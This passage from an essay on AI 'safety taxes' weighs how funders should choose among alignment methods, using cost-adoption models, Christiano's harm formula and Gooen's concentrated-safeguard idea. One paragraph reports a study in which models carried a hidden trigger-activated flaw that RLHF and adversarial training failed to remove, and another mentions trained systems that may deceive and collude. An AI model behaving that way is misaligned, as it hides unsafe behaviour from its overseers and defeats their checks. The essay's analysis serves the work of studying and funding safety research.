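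The three methods that rely on easily obtained feedback share five weaknesses, while the two resource-intensive proposals avoid most of them. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the three methods alone carries high risk.

Their method is too weak to support the exact counts. They ran no experiments, and each entry is their judgement about whether a method could fail, not how often it would. Their text and table are also inconsistent in places. They write that systems trained by iterated amplification may deceive and collude, which would raise that method's count from one to three, and they treat extreme capability as a definite weakness of Scientist AI. No leading system uses either of the expensive proposals, so researchers have had little chance to discover how they fail. Representation engineering is an exception to the pattern, since it seems fairly cheap and has only two weaknesses.

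The overlap among the three cheap methods is more credible, because all of them adjust a pretrained model in similar ways and depend on someone judging its answers correctly. Dung and Mai also cite some experimental support. In a 2024 study, Hubinger and others gave models a hidden flaw that made them behave badly only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, training on good examples and training against attacks could all fail to remove the flaw, even in combination.

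The analysis covers methods for shaping a model but not for monitoring it. A developer that uses RLHF may also run classifiers, probes and sandboxes, which can still work when the training has failed. Anthropic's and Google's probes show that a different kind of safeguard can have low overhead. Favoring low-overhead methods narrows a company's protection mainly when the company keeps adding methods of the same kind, as some software makers did with memory protections that attackers learned to bypass.

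## What this implies for choosing which safety research to fund

Governments and charities that fund safety research can back methods that companies will want for their own reasons, or methods that companies would otherwise neglect. A method that improves performance will probably reach more users, but companies are also more likely to develop it without help. A funder therefore has to compare how widely a method would be adopted with a grant and without one.

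### Letting competition spread safety

AE Studio argued for bundled methods in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), when many policymakers in Washington were growing wary of what they saw as too much focus on safety. It compared alignment to solar and wind power, which people dismissed for decades as expensive luxuries but which now cost less than fossil fuels in many regions. The price of solar power fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents. In 2015 the conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, switched to renewable power because it expected lower and more stable costs. AE Studio thinks competition could spread alignment methods in the same way once they make models better products.

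Funding safety methods that also improve performance is attractive because their spread doesn't depend on a law or on anyone's goodwill. If competition spreads a method, it could stay in use after a change of government and reach developers who have no interest in safety.

But solar power is better evidence for cutting the cost of an expensive method than for looking only for methods with a negative tax. Solar cost more than fossil fuels for most of those decades, so a funder in 1975 who backed only technologies that already paid for themselves would have passed over it. AE Studio itself credits research, government support and large-scale production with bringing the price down. It also wants the government to offer computing credits, grants and preference in contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods. Firms would need less of that help if those methods were already profitable.

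AE Studio lists ten recent papers as evidence that alignment methods can improve performance. In one, models trained to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones matched models trained on far more data, after about an hour of training. As AE Studio describes them, though, four of the ten mainly report better results in mathematics, common sense or planning, so they may be capability gains labelled as safety. Another reduces the performance lost to RLHF but doesn't improve performance overall. One reader asked whether a government could tell safety research from capabilities research that a company had relabelled to win a subsidy. AE Studio also accepts that methods like these are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people.

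A method can make AI more useful without narrowing the cost gap between safe and unsafe advanced AI. Suppose a dangerous version of a future AI system would cost $10 billion to build and a safe version $12 billion, and a new alignment method cuts the cost of each by $2 billion. The safe version still costs $2 billion more, but this safety tax has risen from 20% to 25% of the dangerous version's cost, and more companies can now afford the dangerous version.

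The best approach for funders is to look for methods whose performance gain a developer can't get without the safety, as with cleaner-burning brick kilns. Such methods may be rare in AI. For example, an agent that reviews its plans before acting will probably do better work, but a developer could have it check only whether a plan will succeed, and save a little time by not checking whether the plan is ethical.

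### Funding what companies neglect

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) gave nearly the opposite advice. They argued that governments and charities should favour the research that reduces large-scale risks most relative to how much usefulness it adds. Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, but weaker reasons to reduce risks that fall largely on other people.

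If companies already spend $50 million a year on a problem, a $1 million grant adds 2% and may pay for work they would have done anyway. If they spend $500,000, the same grant triples the total and may well pay for some of the easiest discoveries. Guest and colleagues suggest several areas that may be neglected, such as detecting when a system starts behaving in unfamiliar ways, and creating small examples of dangerous misalignment for researchers to study. Some of their reviewers disagreed with these examples, so even experts may find it hard to rank projects by how much a grant would add to existing spending.

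The advice still allows funding useful methods. As a funder's budget grows, it will run out of projects with very high ratios of risk reduction to added usefulness and move on to projects with lower ones. The ratio can also mislead. Suppose one project would reduce risk by 10 units and add 10 units of usefulness, while another would reduce risk by 1 unit and add 0.1. The second has the higher ratio, but the first would reduce risk ten times as much if no company was going to attempt it.

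Companies sometimes miss profitable methods, as the brick kiln owners in Bangladesh did. AI companies do far more research than kiln owners, so they are less likely to miss a large and simple gain. They could still miss a small gain that takes years of work to find.

The ratio also leaves out a disadvantage of funding neglected methods. If companies don't want to invent a method, they may not want to use it either. A commitment or a law can change that, as Anthropic's policy did for its classifiers, but a funder has to consider how likely such a commitment or law is.

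### Counting the harm from faster progress

Some researchers object to bundled methods because of the performance gain itself. Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe from advanced AI should want advanced AI to arrive later. It rejected the excuse that somebody else would soon make the same discovery, because if every safety researcher reasoned that way, their small contributions to capabilities would add up. Useful ideas can also spread slowly. By Conjecture's account, asking a model to reason step by step took a few years to spread beyond a small group of enthusiasts for the text game AI Dungeon. Others in the discussion doubted that this delay had mattered, because earlier models were too weak to benefit much.

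If Conjecture is right that methods spread slowly, this both strengthens and weakens the case for funding methods that improve safety and performance together. The longer companies would take to find such a method themselves, the more safety a grant adds by funding its discovery sooner, but the performance gain also arrives earlier by the same amount of time.

Conjecture added that small gains compound. A reply pointed out that under steady exponential growth, a one-off gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time:

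time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 + gain)

If capabilities double every year, a 5% gain brings each later milestone forward by about 26 days, whether the gain comes now or in five years. Conjecture replied that it was making the general point that people underestimate such effects at the time. The effect could be larger if an early gain also attracts investment.

Christiano tried to put a number on the harm. In the same discussion, he proposed that

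harm from faster capabilities ÷ benefit to safety = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, which he put at 1% or 10% depending on who is counted. B is how much their work speeds up capabilities, compared with how much they would have sped them up by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%. C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. He guessed 10.

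With A at 1%, a month of work by every safety researcher brings capabilities forward by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 months, or about 45 minutes. Multiplying by C gives a harm equal to 1% of the benefit. Christiano thought that many people in AI safety would put B at about 100%, and even higher for good alignment research, which changes the answer a great deal:

| B | Harm as a share of the benefit, if A is 1% | If A is 10% |
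|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano's final estimate was about 1%, partly because things other than research also speed up AI. He also warned against avoiding every topic that might help capabilities. He guessed that giving up 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety research by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

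These figures are guesses from early 2023 for safety research as a whole. B is the most useful of the three to a funder because it differs between projects. A bundled method improves performance by definition, so its B is probably above average. Christiano also argued that faster progress now can mean slower progress later, because some of the easy discoveries will already have been made. If a year's advance now brought dangerous AI only half a year closer, and time shortly before its arrival was twice as valuable for safety work, the two effects would cancel out. He still thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance.

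Steiner points out in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) that whether a piece of research is beneficial or harmful depends on how it fits into the other research that leads to superintelligent AI. According to *Safety isn’t safety without a social model*, it also depends on who receives an idea and what they do with it. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, although they admit that this would make the findings harder to check. Restricted sharing would also stop competition from spreading a bundled method.

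Safety research can also backfire by making a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion, while an accident would cost the company $2 billion and other people $18 billion. If the chance of an accident is 60%, the company's expected accident loss is $1.2 billion, so it doesn't release the system. If safety research cuts the chance to 40%, the company expects to gain $200 million overall and releases it, leaving other people with an expected loss of $7.2 billion. Unless the system has large benefits for other people, releasing it is worthwhile overall only if the chance of an accident is below 5%.

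Guest and colleagues recommend giving regulators the power to block such releases. If regulators lack that power, a funder should be more cautious about research that would make a dangerous product safer but still not safe.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's distinction between paying a safety tax and reducing it helps show what each kind of funding can achieve. According to LessWrong, researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. In the discussion of Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), policy work that helps developers coordinate falls partly under paying the tax. AE Studio's plan is an extreme case of reducing the tax.

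In the threshold model, paying the tax means raising v, the value users place on safety, or p, the penalty they expect to avoid. Reducing the tax means lowering the cost c or raising the performance gain b. A fine and a saving of the same size have the same effect in the model.

Developers anywhere can copy a cheaper safety method, while a fine applies only where a government can enforce it. But a fine can lead companies to adopt safeguards that will never pay for themselves. The two approaches can also help each other. Anthropic first accepted the cost of its classifiers and then reduced it, and other companies may be more willing to make a similar commitment now that they know how little such a safeguard can cost.

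Reducing the tax can be worthwhile even if it never falls below zero. In the threshold example, cutting the tax from 5% to 0.5% persuades more users to adopt the method than cutting it further to −5%, so a funder who accepted only methods with a negative tax would miss the larger gain. If nearly all users placed no value on safety, the further cut would persuade more of them.

### A tax that changes as AI improves

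The performance gains that justify using a safety method today may not be enough to justify using it with more capable models. Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* treats the safety tax as the amount people must spend on safety for each dollar they spend on capabilities.

Some problems have a lasting solution. Engineers who have learned to build with fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings. Other problems return in new forms, as in computer security, where new systems give attackers new ways in. Suppose a lasting solution costs $10 million to find and almost nothing to apply. The tax is 10% when developers have spent $100 million on capabilities, but only 0.1% when they have spent $10 billion. If the problem instead grows along with capabilities, the tax could stay at 10%, and developers would need to spend $1 billion on safety by the time they have spent $10 billion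 on capabilities.

Many problems mix the two. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because weak technology can do little harm, and to rise while researchers are still learning to make the technology safe. It should then fall to a long-run level. Coordination is harder if the peak is high or arrives suddenly. Companies may find a long peak harder to bear than a brief one, and the long-run level determines how much they must keep giving up for safety while they compete.

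Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, guesses that the safety tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to gain enough power to cause an existential catastrophe. By the time AI is far more capable than people, it may have worked out much of the theory of aligning such systems. In between, AI could speed up capabilities research much more than safety research, partly because progress on capabilities is easier to measure.

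Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture. The later fall in the safety tax may require philosophical judgement. In a reply, Will Aldred questioned whether AI would have that judgement by then, since models had improved most in subjects with clear right and wrong answers.

If the safety tax has yet to peak, funders can infer little from a method's performance gain today about how large its tax will be when safety matters most. RLHF made early chatbots more useful, but it relies on human ratings, and people may not be able to rate the work of systems much more capable than they are. Cotton-Barratt therefore favours preparing now for companies and governments to accept a high tax later, and speeding up uses of AI that would help them get through the most dangerous period. Automated safety research could lower the peak. AE Studio also supports it, and thinks AI agents would be worth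 running on alignment research even if only about 1% of their output was useful.

### Expensive safeguards for a few tasks

A high tax is easier to accept if it applies to very little of what a system does. That is the idea behind *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen's proposal to reserve very safe agents for the riskiest tasks. If the safe agent costs m times as much as an ordinary one and handles a fraction f of otherwise similar tasks, the overhead is

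f × (m − 1)

Using an agent that costs 100 times as much as the standard one for 0.1% of tasks raises the total cost by 9.9%. Gooen concludes that research on safeguards that multiply costs by 10 or 100 could be very valuable. A funder who backed only cheap methods would exclude this research.

An overhead of 9.9% is still close to the level Leike thought might be prohibitive. If the safe agent cost only ten times as much, the overhead would be 0.9%, and adoption in the threshold example would rise from about 2% to 61%. So concentrating the tax makes expensive methods more practical, but cutting their cost still matters.

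Gooen thinks some of the dangerous tasks are fairly obvious, such as developing the most advanced AI models. Companies could also redesign their work so that risky steps pass through a few trusted agents, just as they let only a few employees use the company's bank account. A reader of the original post asked what the "top n%" of tasks was meant to measure, since companies already screen every request for dangerous uses. Gooen answered that he also meant work where mistakes would be serious, such as changes to a database for a nuclear weapons programme.

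Gooen expects that if a company offered a more reliable agent at 100 times the price, customers would use it for some of their most important work. But they would choose the tasks where they themselves had the most to lose. A customer whose mistakes would mainly hurt others would have less reason to pay, so the market alone would probably leave some of the worst risks unaddressed.

The benefit of the safe agent depends on how concentrated the risk is. If 0.1% of tasks carry 80% of the risk and the safe agent removes 90% of the risk from those tasks, total risk falls by 72%. If those tasks carry only 10% of the risk, total risk falls by 9% for the same money. Gooen accepts that risk might be widely spread but doesn't expect it to be.

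### A ten-year comparison

A simple calculation can bring these arguments together:

value of a grant = s × a × T − h

Here s is the benefit per year if every developer used the method, and a is the extra share of developers who use it because of the grant. T is how many years this difference lasts, and h is the harm from faster capabilities. Suppose a funder looks ten years ahead and s is one unit a year for every method.

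The first project would develop a method whose performance gains cover its cost. The method would reach 95% adoption, but companies would have found it a year later anyway. The second project would develop a method that improves safety but not performance. No one would develop this method otherwise, though only 20% adoption is expected. The third project would cut the cost of the second method, raising its adoption from 20% to 65% four years sooner than would otherwise happen.

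| Project | Extra adoption (a) | Years (T) | Value before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paying method, one year sooner | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| New unbundled method | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Cheaper version, four years sooner | 45% | 4 | 1.8 |

All the figures are invented, but the adoption rates are consistent with the threshold example. Of the users in that example, 95% would adopt a method that saves about 4.6% of running costs, 20% would adopt one with a net cost of about 5.4%, and 65% would adopt one with a net cost of 0.5%.

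Funding the method that also improves performance adds the least value, even though its adoption is by far the highest, because nearly all of that adoption would have happened without the grant. Each year of delay that the grant avoids is worth 0.95, so the first project is worth more than the second if companies would have taken more than 2.0 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1 years, to find the method themselves. The brick kilns show that such a delay is possible, but it seems less likely where several large companies are already working on the same problem.

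Other assumptions matter about as much:

- The table assumes that users adopt each method at once. If the unbundled method took five years to climb steadily to 20%, its value would fall to 1.5. The first project would still be worth 0.95 if its adoption took just as long, since the grant would move the whole climb forward by a year. It would then overtake the second at about 1.6 years.
- The table assumes that every project succeeds. If the self-paying method was certain to work, the unbundled one would need at least a 47.5% chance of success to match it.
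- The second project's value assumes that its method stays expensive. If someone would cut the cost after four years anyway, the method would have 20% adoption for four years and 65% for six, and developing it would be worth 4.7. The cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell sharply within about a year, so a funder shouldn't assume that today's overhead will last.
- The table gives every year the same weight. If each of the last five years mattered three times as much as each of the first five, with the total unchanged, a self-paying method that arrived in the first year instead of the second would be worth only 0.475. The unbundled method would still be worth 2.0, provided it kept working as AI improved.

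The last step is to subtract h. Suppose A is 5% and C is 10 in Christiano's formula, so the harm, as a share of the safety benefit, is half of B. Suppose also that B is 100% for the method that improves performance directly and 10% for the unbundled method. For the version that needs less computing power, suppose B is 20%, because it frees some computing power that developers can use for capabilities.

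| Project | Value before harm | Harm (h) | Value after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paying method, one year sooner | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| New unbundled method | 2.0 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Cheaper version, four years sooner | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.62 |

The first project is now the better choice only if companies would have taken more than four years to find the method. Using Christiano's guess of 10% for B on every project would make the harm 5% for each and keep the threshold at 2.1 years. If B were 200% or more for the method that also improves performance, the harm would equal or exceed the benefit, and the grant would not be justified however long companies would have taken to find the method.

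### Questions to ask of a proposal

A funder can rarely estimate these numbers well, but can ask applicants about each of them.

- For s, how much harm would the method prevent if every developer used it? The applicant should name a safety test that a more capable model wouldn't pass just by reasoning better. A method that fails in the same situations as existing safeguards adds little, and so does one that will stop working with the next generation of models.
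- For a, which developers would use the method because of this grant, and what would it cost them after any savings? If they could keep the performance gain and drop the protection, the funder should count only those likely to keep both. Users who would respond by taking more risks also reduce the benefit.
- For T, who else is working on the problem, and when would they probably succeed? If the method would pay for itself, the applicant should be able to explain why no company has already developed it.
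- For h, how much would the work speed up capabilities, and who would receive the results? The funder should also ask whether the method could make a dangerous product just safe enough to release. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* suggests looking at the researchers too, because people with many ideas can drop the ones that help capabilities more than safety, while people committed to one big idea may not.

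The funder should then multiply the result by the project's chance of success and divide by the size of the grant. In the example, the unbundled method is worth four times as much, after subtracting harm, as the one that also improves performance. If both are equally likely to succeed, the unbundled method is the better choice unless it costs more than four times as much to develop.
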